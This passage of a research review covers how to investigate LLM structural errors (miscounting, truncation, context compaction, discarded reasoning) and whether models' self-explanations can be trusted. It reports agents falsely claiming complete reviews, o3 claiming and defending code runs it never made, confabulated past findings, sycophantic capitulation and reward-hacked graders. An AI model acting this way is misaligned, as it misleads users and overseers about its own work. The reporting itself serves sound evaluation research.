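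That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. As with the carries in addition, the model may not use the information a probe can read, and a last layer that pushes towards "1" on every prompt may do so regardless of the correct count. The suppression account would be more convincing if removing those parts restored the right answers. Datta and colleagues did show that the failure isn't simply due to missing information about letters, at least in models of this size.

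Venkatesh ran a removal experiment of this kind on a related task. The prompt contained the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how often it appeared. Each "apple" was exactly one token, so splitting couldn't cause an error. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8 on every run, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 on every run. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In the three that failed, the logit lens showed the wrong number becoming dominant 85–93% of the way through the network, and Venkatesh traced the change to particular feed-forward blocks.

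Removing the block changed some of the wrong answers but seldom corrected them. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the block's output left the answer at 8 for lists of nine to eleven words and changed it to 16 for lists of twelve and fifteen. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh replaced the output with its average over other prompts, and the model then answered 11 for ten words, 11 for eleven and 13 for twelve. These answers are closer to the correct counts, so the block contributes to the error but isn't its only cause.

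Venkatesh's probes recovered the count almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompts differed only in the number of repetitions, so a probe that detected only the prompt's length, from the position of the last token, would have scored just as well.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tokens more directly. They asked seven larger models, of 14 to 72 billion parameters, to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. Some lists held common English words and others held random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models did better on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B scored 70% on the words and 92% on the random strings. As Ait Hou and colleagues acknowledge, random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the extra tokens may still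 have reduced accuracy, but by less than this advantage raised it.

The mistakes also differed between models in ways you wouldn't expect if they all came from the same problem with the input. Qwen2.5-32B tended to replace odd numbers with even ones, and in one comparison got every list of ten items right but only 5% of the lists of eleven. When Llama-3.1-70B got a list wrong, its answer was almost always too low. Ait Hou and colleagues found that scaling down and reversing the output of one late block repaired 20–25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models. The same intervention repaired only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of mistake, so two models can give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons.

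Counting items in a list differs from counting letters because spaces mark where each item ends, however many tokens it contains, while nothing marks the letters inside a token. The two list studies show that models can miscount even when tokenization doesn't hide what they are counting, but tokenization may still cause errors when it does.

### When "I read tokens, not letters" is false

There is still a good argument for blaming tokenization. A model that received letters one at a time wouldn't have to learn how its tokens are spelled, and would probably have become good at counting letters sooner. A commenter on the second Language Log post calls tokenization "the root cause of this pathology" on roughly these grounds, adding that the model completes text and doesn't count. Tokenization may explain why letter counting is hard for language models in general, but an investigator needs to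 find out why this model miscounted this word. If the model's activations held the right count and a late layer favoured "2" regardless, splitting the word into different tokens might not have fixed the error. The model's remark about tokens would then be a confabulated explanation, even though it is true of language models in general.

In an example from the same post, the linguist Mark Liberman asked ChatGPT how many e's there are in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. It listed the words with a count for each, but got 10 of the 71 wrong and left some words out. It then gave a total of 56, although its own counts added up to 55 and the correct number is 50. Tokenization could explain a miscount like "becomes: 3". It's much harder to see how it could explain the wrong sum, because by then the numbers were already written out in the conversation.

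A model can also describe the weakness correctly without being able to use the description. One reader asked ChatGPT to comment on the first Language Log post. It replied that the example shows how even sophisticated AI makes basic errors, and in the same sentence claimed that the correct number of r's in "strawberry" is one. Such a reply would look much the same whatever had gone wrong inside the model. For the same reason, a model that always attributes its errors to tokenization would score well on a test containing only tokenization errors.

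### Testing one error

The first step is to get the model to make the error again, which has become harder. *llms and the seahorse emoji* (duncan.dev, 2025) says that most models got the "strawberry" question wrong until recently. When Liberman asked ChatGPT for the total a second time, it gave the right answer along with working Python code. Current models usually count letters with the help of code or written reasoning, as they do sums, and once a model has spelled out a word, the separate letters are in its context window. Uzan and Pinter's percentages come from older models that had to answer with a number straight away, so they are weak evidence about today's models. The investigator should switch off tools and written reasoning if the original error occurred without them, and otherwise check whether the model spelled the word correctly before it counted.

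The investigator also needs the actual token IDs. Many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so "strawberry" after a space and "strawberry" after a quotation mark can be different tokens. In December 2024, a reader of Language Log found that ChatGPT answered correctly when asked for the instances of the letter R in the word "strawberry", in quotation marks, but still said two when asked "How many Rs are in strawberry?" The two questions were worded differently and may also have used different tokens for "strawberry", so the comparison doesn't show whether tokenization caused the error.

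With an open model, the cleanest test is to change how a word is split into tokens without changing the word itself. If the vocabulary contains the pieces, "strawberry" can be entered as str/aw/berry, as straw/berry or as ten single letters. The investigator feeds in the token IDs directly and compares error rates. Boman, who proposes this test, warns that even a clear drop in errors doesn't prove that tokenization is the only cause. At temperature zero, repeating a prompt gives the same answer every time, so the investigator has to reword the question to get variation.

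Models rarely receive an ordinary word as single letters, so splitting "strawberry" into ten letters may change the answer simply because the form is unfamiliar. For instance, it might stop the model from repeating a stored answer about strawberries. The control is another unusual split that keeps most letters inside longer tokens. Suppose a model miscounts in 70 of 100 rewordings with the normal tokens, in 20 with single letters and in 65 with the unusual longer pieces. Exposing the letters then reduces the error rate by 50 percentage points, while unusual splitting alone reduces it by 5, so tokenization is a good explanation of most of the errors. If both splits had reduced the errors to 20, a stored answer would be the better guess.

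People testing a closed model usually can't supply token IDs, so they have to respell the word, for example as s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y. This is weaker evidence. Boman describes respelling as an aid to representation, because it changes the text as well as the tokens. It also makes counting easier by separating the letters, so an improvement might come from seeing the letters or just from the easier task. Two controls, adapted from Boman's proposals for testing written reasoning, help to interpret an improvement. One is to supply a spelling with an r missing, s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-y, while still asking about "strawberry". If the answer drops to two, the model is counting from the spelling it was given. The other is to spell out an unrelated word of the same length, which should make no difference if the model is helped by seeing the letters of "strawberry".

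The experiment with repeated apples shows that an edit can fix the answer without revealing what caused the error. In Llama-3.2-3B, putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words produced the right count. Venkatesh had checked that ten words gave ten tokens, so the tokenizer hadn't merged any of the words, but the answers alone couldn't have ruled that out. The new separators changed how strongly a late block pushed towards 14. The same edits didn't help in Llama-3.2-1B.

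The investigator also has to separate the effects of word length and letter count from tokenization, since both predict errors. One comparison can use words of equal length that contain the target letter equally often but are split into tokens differently. Another can use words with similar splits but different counts. Invented words help because the model can't have memorized an answer for them. To check for a habitual answer, the investigator can ask about other words that contain three of some letter, such as the a's in "banana". If the model outputs "two" there as well, it may just be biased toward small numbers. If it also outputs "two" when the letters are laid out one by one, the fault probably lies in the counting or the output, in which case an explanation that mentions only tokens is wrong.

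### The seahorse emoji

Another small question that became popular in 2025 was whether there is a seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has never had one, though many people are certain they remember it. *Long time no sea* (2026) found one in the manual of a Toshiba word processor from 1988, but the later Japanese emoji sets on phones never included it. Chatbots often said that the emoji existed, produced a fish or a horse, noticed the mistake and tried again, sometimes for pages.

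The programmer Theia Vogel analysed this in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* According to Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, Vogel used the logit lens and found that the late layers build something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". For an emoji that exists, this combination leads to the right output. According to an explanation quoted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025), the network finally compares the combination with every token it can write, and the software picks the closest match, such as a fish. Spicker says Vogel looked at GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3. The logit lens requires access to a model's weights, so the internal evidence can only have come from Llama.

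Spicker infers that the models know the right facts and lack only a token to express them, so more factual training wouldn't help. This seems wrong for two reasons. First, tokenizers that work on bytes can write any Unicode character as a sequence of byte tokens, even if the character has no token of its own. The models failed because the emoji doesn't exist, not because their vocabulary lacks a token for it. Second, a model that says the emoji exists has a fact wrong. Vogel, quoted by duncan.dev, says models may have picked up the belief from the many people who share it, or generalized from the other sea animals in Unicode. The false belief makes the model begin an answer it can't finish, so correcting the belief should prevent the error.

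Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a rival theory that attributes the error to tokenization. It holds that the model breaks "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", which leads it towards sea life and hence to the tropical fish. This is easy to test, because if the split were the cause, models should have the same trouble with existing emojis whose names break into two tokens, and splitting "seahorse" differently should change the result. The theory is more useful for explaining why the model then corrects itself. Statements followed by corrections are common in training text, so once the model has produced the fish, a correction is a likely continuation.

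Most of the explanations that models give along the way are of that kind. In one output saved by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the model passes off a wrong emoji as a joke ("JUST KIDDING!"), as if the error were deliberate. It then announces a final answer with the code U+1F9AB, which is the code for the beaver emoji. Its corrections are often accurate, but it could make them from the visible text alone, for example by seeing that a blowfish isn't a seahorse. None of them explains why every attempt fails.

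Newer models no longer seem to make the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* put that question to GPT-5.4 and four other models, and all five answered no. GPT-5.4 added that people sometimes use fish or dragon emoji instead, which can cause confusion. The models voted on a yes-or-no question, and at least one cited web pages, so this was an easier test than asking them to write the emoji.

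## Context limits: explaining text and reasoning the model no longer has

A model can drop a carry or miscount letters even when the whole question is in its context window. Other structural errors happen because something the model needed is missing from the window or has too little effect on the answer. Software can cut text off before the model receives it, replace earlier work with a summary, or delete the chain of thought from earlier turns. The model can also receive a passage but use it badly because of the passage's position or the length of the input. In each case, the model seems to the user to have ignored something it was given, but the evidence it has when the user asks what went wrong differs.

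### Text that never arrives

Some applications cut a long file at a fixed length or drop the oldest messages as a conversation grows. Office documents can also lose text before the model gets them, because a program called an extractor usually converts them to plain text first. According to *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026), extractors for Word files can drop headers, footers, footnotes, text boxes and tracked insertions. In one example, the extractor read only the main body of a manual, so the model's summary left out the pressure limit and gave no sign that anything was missing.

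The model's copy of the manual has no pressure limit in it, so if the user asks why the limit was left out, both "I overlooked it" and "I judged it unimportant" would be false. The model could reread its copy and correctly answer that the text contains no pressure limit, but it can't know that an extractor removed the limit.

Models are also poor at noticing gaps. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning, reached an F1 score of 71.2%. (F1 combines the share of missing lines a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.) Three models were also tested on finding stray lines inserted into poems, and they found nearly all of them. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average.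 Fu and colleagues suggest that the network's attention mechanism, which works by matching against tokens that are present, has nothing to match where a line is missing. This is plausible, though a placeholder also shows the model where to look. These models are from 2025, but they could compare the copy with the original, which a model reading a truncated file cannot do.

Models often fill gaps in a text as if they had read the missing parts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested two models on questions that the supplied reference material covered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

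To test for truncation, the investigator should look at the request the application sent, which may differ from the file the user uploaded. If the passage is absent, the investigator adds it and reruns the model. As a control, the investigator also runs the model with a passage of the same length that lacks the relevant fact.

A false claim to have read something is not evidence of truncation, because agents also make such claims about files they never opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of a hundred or more files, all small enough to fit in the context window. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention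 the gap. Nothing had been cut off, and the list of files the agent had opened was in its context.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a similar case, in a session with no sign of lost context, in which Claude Fable 5 misdescribed a script it hadn't checked. After the user objected and the model looked at the source documents, it wrote "I made up what rebuild_paper1a_strong.py does". This admission seems accurate, but the model could have reached it by comparing its earlier claim with the file.

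### Text the model has but uses badly

The best-known position effect is "lost in the middle". *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) summarizes Liu and colleagues' original finding that models answer most accurately when the relevant information is at the beginning or end of the input, less accurately when it is in the middle, and less accurately overall as the input grows. Later results are less consistent. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) tested five input lengths with the one relevant document placed first, in the middle or last. The loss in the middle was strongest in the shorter inputs, while in longer ones accuracy fell when the document came early. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), accuracy generally fell as inputs grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, but two Qwen3 models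 did worst at 4,000 and then partly recovered. A model that says it missed a passage because the passage was in the middle is therefore repeating a generalization that may not hold for that model at that input length.

The model may not have missed the passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the evidence for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000-token inputs, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same number as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%.

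Distraction by the essays can't be the whole reason. Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues used blank space as the filler, and when they blocked the model from attending to the filler at all, which left only the greater distance between evidence and question. It still fell when they moved the evidence to just before the question. The size of the effect varied widely. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, Claude 3.5 fell by 67.6 points from 82.2% on the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o fell by one point, and Gemini improved on a set of maths problems.

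One of their examples includes a false explanation. The problem states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. After 25,000 spaces, the model restated all three facts and wrote that x2 equals 100. It then said the problem was unsolvable because "we do not have the value of x2". Someone who read only that sentence would suspect truncation, but the value was in both the input and the model's own answer.

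In cases like this the model can still see everything when the user asks what went wrong. It will often find the passage on the second attempt and say that it overlooked it the first time, which is an inference from the mismatch between the passage and its answer. To check, the investigator can change position and length separately:

- For position, move the passage to the start, middle and end while keeping the total length the same.
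- For length, remove irrelevant text while keeping the passage and the question in the same order. Replacing that text with blank space removes the distraction but keeps the length.
- For retrieval, ask the model in a fresh run to copy the passage out. If it can, "I didn't see it" becomes doubtful, though a request to copy also directs the model to the passage in a way the original question did not.

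Du and colleagues' remedy can also test whether context length is hurting a model's performance. They had the model recite the relevant evidence, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. This improved GPT-4o's performance by up to 4% on a long-context benchmark. The models they tested are now old, and the proprietary ones that Smyth and colleagues tested have windows of 500,000 to about a million tokens, so the investigator has to measure the drop in performance again for the model being investigated.

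### Work replaced by a summary

When a long session fills the window, most coding agents have a model write a summary of the earlier part and continue from that. Developers call this compaction. *KVMem* (2026) states the basic problem formally. If C is the summarizing step, there can be two different histories with

H₁ ≠ H₂ but C(H₁) = C(H₂)

and a model that has only the summary can't tell which of the two happened. If the difference between them is the reason for an error, the model can't recover that reason from the summary, however good it is at introspection.

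*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) extracted 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of them. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can recover a specification from the files it has written, but usually not an instruction to leave something alone. Losses also accumulate with repeated summarizing. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 retained 53% of a set of safety rules after one round and 10% after five, although its prompt included an instruction to keep them.

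In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied how summarizing an agent's history affects its account of its own work. Their agent, running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, had to find and fix the cause of stray line breaks in text copied from a terminal program. In its chain of thought, it concluded that an extension could intercept the program's copy function, and it decided to build one. Before it had written any of the extension, its context window filled and software compacted the history into a summary. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that the copy function could not be intercepted, contradicting its earlier conclusion.

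The researchers repeatedly restarted this session from the moment before compaction. The agent carried out its original plan in all 15 runs with the full history, but in only 13 of 35 with an ordinary summary. The summary therefore increased the rate of abandoning the plan by an estimated 63 percentage points. The full-history runs needed a slightly different model configuration to fit the longer text, but a check with another compaction method suggested that this didn't favour them. When GPT-6.1 Terra continued the same session from a summary, it kept the plan in none of 20 runs.

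In 14 of the 22 Qwen runs that abandoned it, the agent believed that intercepting the function was impossible. The model that wrote the summaries never saw the chain of thought where the agent had resolved the question, and 26 of the 35 summaries already contained the flat claim that it couldn't be done. Some agents then adopted this claim as their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API to intercept copySelection", though it had never confirmed this. The agent confabulated this explanation from a false record of its own past, which was the only record it had.

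The false verdict may not have caused the agent to change course, though. Woolford and Suzuki found no clear link in the Qwen runs between a summary's content on this point and whether the agent kept its plan, and some agents overturned a very negative summary within a few dozen steps. Restoring the history shows that the compaction mattered, but not which missing part did. A narrower test would add one sentence to the summary stating the earlier decision, and compare the effect with that of adding a sentence about something else. Six runs under another compaction method were close to this test. In each, the agent recovered its old plan by querying a tool that searched the full record. Five agents followed the plan at once and succeeded. The sixth queried the tool only after committing to a different approach. All six agents chose to use the tool, so these may have been the more careful runs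 anyway.

Models don't always invent information they have lost. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long and asked Claude about 20 of them. Claude answered 8 correctly and said the other 12 were gone. When a question names a specific drug, a model can easily notice that the summary doesn't mention it. When a summary states a wrong conclusion, nothing is visibly missing, which is probably why the coding agents rarely checked for gaps.

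### Reasoning removed between turns

A model may no longer have its chain of thought by the time the user replies. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* states that the user's messages and the model's visible replies carry over to the next turn, while the reasoning tokens are discarded. For Claude models up to the 4.5 generation, AWS's *Extended thinking* says that the interface automatically ignores reasoning from previous turns. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that newer models can use earlier reasoning if the application sends it back unchanged.

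When a user asks "how did you get that?", the model may still have its answer but no longer have the reasoning behind it. Any method it describes is then reconstructed from the answer, perhaps with the help of activations stored for the visible text.

Transluce suspected that this had contributed to false claims by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Its report *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson et al., 2025) describes a version that had no tool for running code but claimed to have run some, at times on a laptop of its own. When users questioned these claims, the model justified them in detail.

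Transluce offered several hypotheses. Some apply to language models generally: they make things up, they tend to go along with users' assumptions, they learn to exploit whatever their training rewards, and a model trained with a code tool may behave as if it still has one. Two are more specific to reasoning models. One is that training that rewards only the final answer doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't do something. The other is that a model has to invent an account when a user asks about a previous turn, because its reasoning from that turn has been removed. Transluce found that false claims of using a code tool were more common in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models of the time. But this comparison doesn't separate the hypotheses, because the two families differ in training as well as in having reasoning to discard. Outsiders also couldn't restore o3's hidden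 reasoning to test its effect.

Removed reasoning can explain only part of the behaviour. When o3 first claimed to have run a program, its reasoning for that turn was still in its context and showed no program running. The removal could matter only later, when the user challenged the claim. By then the only record left in context was o3's own statement that it had run the code, so defending that statement was consistent with everything in its context.

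Training is the better supported cause of the first claim. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that it trained against such claims by using impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The wider problem persisted in the later GPT-5.6 models, which claimed or implied a complete review in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on Smyth and colleagues' benchmark.

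Testing the hypothesis about removed reasoning requires a model whose chain of thought the investigator can read and restore. The investigator asks the same follow-up question with the original reasoning restored, with it removed, and with it replaced by unrelated reasoning of similar length. If the false justifications become rarer only with the original reasoning, its removal was a cause. This test isn't possible with every model. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *Responses API Context Management*, quotes the company's guide as saying that the model isn't shown reasoning from an older turn even if developers send it. Even where the original reasoning can be restored, it may have left out the actual cause of the answer.

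### A secret choice that was never made

In all these cases the missing information once existed, but sometimes a user asks a model about a decision it never made. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, demonstrated this with a guessing game played by two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model received a list of ten numbered options, with instructions to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". It was later asked which option it had chosen.

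One would naturally assume that the model picked something and held it in mind. But with fixed weights, everything inside the network after "DONE" is determined by the text so far:

state = F(prompt + "DONE")

Every game had the same text up to the question, and the network computes its stored activations from that text, so every game was in the same state. If the model then answers 3 in one game and 7 in another, the difference arose after the question, from the software's random choice among likely tokens.

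If the identical state had contained one choice common to all the games, the answers should have clustered on it, but Shkolnikov found them spread across the ten options. Answering at temperature zero wouldn't show that the model had secretly chosen a number either. It would give the same number every time, but that number would come from its state after reading the question, which is new text whose wording can shift the answer.

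Shkolnikov then wrote a choice into the context: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models gave about 99.9% of the probability to option 8 when asked the same question, and they recovered the number listed beside that option in all 160 cases. These models can evidently keep and report an existing secret choice. Earlier researchers had asked a model about its secret at several points in a game, got changing answers and concluded that its belief was drifting. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift when no choice existed, but it almost vanished when the context contained one.

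Shkolnikov's experiment on explanations matters most for someone investigating errors. The software sampled a choice and added it to the conversation, and the model's later answers stuck to that choice in about 99% of branches. When asked why it had chosen that option, the model explained whichever one had come up. The branches that ended with 3 and those that ended with 7 were identical before the sampling, so a reason for preferring 3 to 7 can't have separated them. In a control, the context supplied both a choice and a reason for it, that the option was even-numbered, and the model repeated that reason. However, the scoring mainly checked which option an explanation named, so we can learn little from the experiment about the quality of the reasons.

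A model that reasons before it replies might really choose a number by writing "I'll take 7" in its chain of thought. The choice would then be part of the text and could affect later answers. If the application deletes that reasoning before the next turn, the question of which number the model chose still has a true answer, but the model may no longer have it. If the model never wrote any reasoning, as in Shkolnikov's games, there is no true answer. The model's reply could look exactly the same in both cases.

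The same distinction applies to errors. Suppose a model counting the r's in "strawberry" gives "three" a probability of 55% and "two" 45%, and the software happens to pick "two". The model's internal computation explains why "two" got as much as 45%, whether or not the model can report it. Nothing else in the network explains why the software picked "two" this time, because the draw took place outside the network. A user who asks "why did you say two?" is usually asking about both the probability and the draw. An investigator can separate them by rerunning the identical text many times and recording how often each answer appears.

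## Asking a model why it failed

Once interventions have identified the cause of an error, the investigator can ask the model why it made it. A single reply may depend on the wording of the question, the rest of the conversation and chance. Varying these one at a time shows how much each matters.

### Get the answer first

The request for an explanation should come in a separate message after the error, because asking for reasons can change the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three open models play American residents in a survey about affordable housing near their homes. Each model answered 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief reason, and a brief reason followed by the choice. When the reason came first, the share of choices that differed from those made without giving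 reasons was 20.6% for Qwen 2.5 14B, 29.7% for Phi-4 14B and 35.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some of these choices would have changed anyway. As a rough estimate of how many, 3.6% of choices changed for Qwen, 20.6% for Phi-4 and 1.4% for Gemma when the reason came last. Putting the reason first therefore seems to explain most of the changes in Qwen and Gemma, but only about a third of those in Phi-4. An investigator who adds "explain your answer" to a prompt that produced a miscount may get a correct count or a different mistake, and then the explanation isn't about the original error.

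It is better to save the conversation just after the wrong answer and put each question to a separate copy. If the investigator asks several questions in one copy, the model's first explanation becomes part of the text that shapes the later ones.

### Ask in the original conversation and in a fresh one

A model asked about its failure in the original conversation may be able to use activations stored while it was answering. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Before asking, they altered the stored activations. Removing or replacing those for the document never changed the model's report, but swapping in activations for the same question and answer from a run with a different document changed it every time.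 The models evidently relied on something stored while they answered, not on rereading the document. The experiment doesn't show how often such reports are right, because it kept only runs in which the model had first answered and reported as expected. Reporting where an answer came from may also be easier than reporting a dropped carry.

In the fresh conversation, the investigator quotes the question and the wrong answer as a transcript, says that a language model wrote the answer, and asks what caused the mistake. The investigator should not resend the original messages in their original roles, because the network would compute the same activations again. The investigator should also switch off any memory feature that carries information between conversations.

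If the model names a cause only in the original conversation, it may have had access to something that isn't in the transcript. But models also treat text differently when it is labelled as their own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as 5 × 16 = 96 in models' reasoning and asked the models to check it. They then put the same claims in a user's message, a tool's output or a memory block. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but rejected 60% of them when they came from a user. The most effective label significantly increased rejections in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the planted error, so the label affected what they said more than what they could compute.

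Addressing a model as "you" may also bias its answer in its own favour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict how they and "capable AI agents in general" would behave on nine evaluations. The general predictions correlated with a model's actual behaviour about as well as its predictions about itself did (0.28 and 0.24). On evaluations where a high rate would be harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general.

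Another advantage of a fresh conversation is that it leaves out the exchange that went wrong. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's score on a set of competition maths problems fell from 66.2% to 25.0% when its context included a wrong attempt, even though the model was told the attempt was wrong. Most other models lost less, and one improved on one set of problems. Quoting the mistake in a new conversation may not remove this effect entirely, since the wrong answer is still in the text.

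In *Do not yell at the language model*, which discusses the Replit incident, the programmer Sean Goedecke recommends correcting a model matter-of-factly or starting again, and never forcing it to admit a mistake. Goedecke argues that accusations make the model act more like an incompetent assistant, but offers no experiment to support this. Investigators have a simpler reason to avoid accusations, because an accusation signals what kind of reply the user wants.

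### Repeat the question

A single reply can be very unrepresentative of how a model usually explains itself. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted thoughts into the reasoning of three open models while the models were writing lists. For a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, one inserted thought was to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The researchers then asked why Einstein was missing. Across 50 list requests, each run 100 times, Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason 70.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35.3% and Qwen3-8B 14.2%. Qwen3-235B's rate for individual requests ranged from 16% to 99%.

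The figure for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues report a follow-up question for every run with an inserted thought, but in 43.6% of those runs for DeepSeek-R1 the item was still on the list, so the question was about an omission that hadn't happened.

If a share p of n replies names some cause, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a cause named in half the replies, the margin of error is 22 percentage points with 20 replies and 10 points with 100. If a cause never appears in 100 replies, its true rate is probably below 3%.

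Replies to one saved conversation all start from the same text and, as in Shkolnikov's guessing game, from the same state of the network. The error they explain has the same cause, so if half blame only tokenization and half blame only a lapse of attention, at least half are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model that has learned one standard explanation will repeat it whether or not it is true. A hundred replies about one miscount also can't show how the model explains miscounts in general.

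### Leave out suggested causes

A question such as "Was that because of tokenization?" tests whether the model will agree. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured something close to this in fifteen models. After each model chose the better of two responses, the experimenter calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The models could reread their first reply, which included their reasons. When that reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although it could still read what it had chosen. A one-word wrong answer such as "two" also gives a model little to check a suggested explanation against.

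Pressure had a much larger effect. When the user acknowledged the model's real choice but called the other response much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. These were matters of opinion, so giving in wasn't necessarily a mistake, but a user who is sure why a model failed may put the same kind of pressure on it.

Models can also credit a suggestion that had no influence. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) put suggested answers into questions and asked eleven models what their answers had relied on. They reran the questions without the suggestion to tell when it had mattered. GPT-5 mini cited the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it had changed the answer, but also in 65% of those where it had no influence. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 55% and 23%. The other nine models cited influential suggestions only 1–31% of the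 time.

Telling a model to disregard suggestive language may not help. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. One tool did nothing, though it was described as clearing "accumulated state" and starting fresh. Whatever the ratings measure, they fell by 1.17 points on average after the models used this tool, even though the task was still impossible. Telling the models to ignore such language failed to suppress the effect in two of the four.

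None of these experiments tested whether a model would accept a false structural cause for a real error. Researchers have to measure how readily a particular model does this, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the suggestion doesn't affect the other replies.

### Ask before and after revealing the right answer

Before the correct answer is revealed, the question should give no sign that anything went wrong, as in "How did you arrive at that answer?" The reply shows what method the model claims to have used, and sometimes whether it notices the error unprompted. After the reveal, the model can compare the two answers and work out a likely cause from the difference. In a third version, the questioner says that the answer is wrong but doesn't give the right one. This helps separate the effect of learning that there was an error from the effect of seeing the correction.

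*ReplayRCA* (2026) suggests that noticing a failure and diagnosing it are different skills. Four models diagnosed 62 failed agent runs afterwards and supervised the same runs live. The researchers measured how much the models' interventions helped. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points afterwards and 30.6 live. The other three models showed no significant difference.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) contains the largest set of explanations that models gave after learning the correct answers. Lee gave six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the ages and asked what had led the model to its original choices. Models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of them. DeepSeek V4 used "stereotype"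 or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Yet when the models saw the texts without any description of their source, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy (23%, against 33% for guessing) and the highest average stated confidence (88%).

Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of the model's process. The results fit that view but don't establish it. DeepSeek V4's diagnosis of stereotyping may well be correct, since it assigned the teenager's formal answer to one of the adults in 38 of those 42 sessions. But anyone who saw the true ages beside its choices could have suggested the same thing. The comparison between models is also a little unfair, because Lee asked for explanations of correct answers too, and Claude Fable 5 got 94% right without any description of the source, so it had few errors to explain.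 GPT-4o is a more informative comparison because it was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek V4 but mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations. How readily a model criticizes itself is therefore a poor guide to how often it errs.

The study covers only three short texts. Lee counted explanations by matching words. This method can't show whether a model that wrote "stereotype" was criticizing its own answer, and it could miss a model that blamed the setup in unexpected words. Judging age by formality is also a learned bias, not a structural error. No one has yet shown that models attribute a dropped carry or a truncated file to themselves as readily.

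### Ask about an error that never happened

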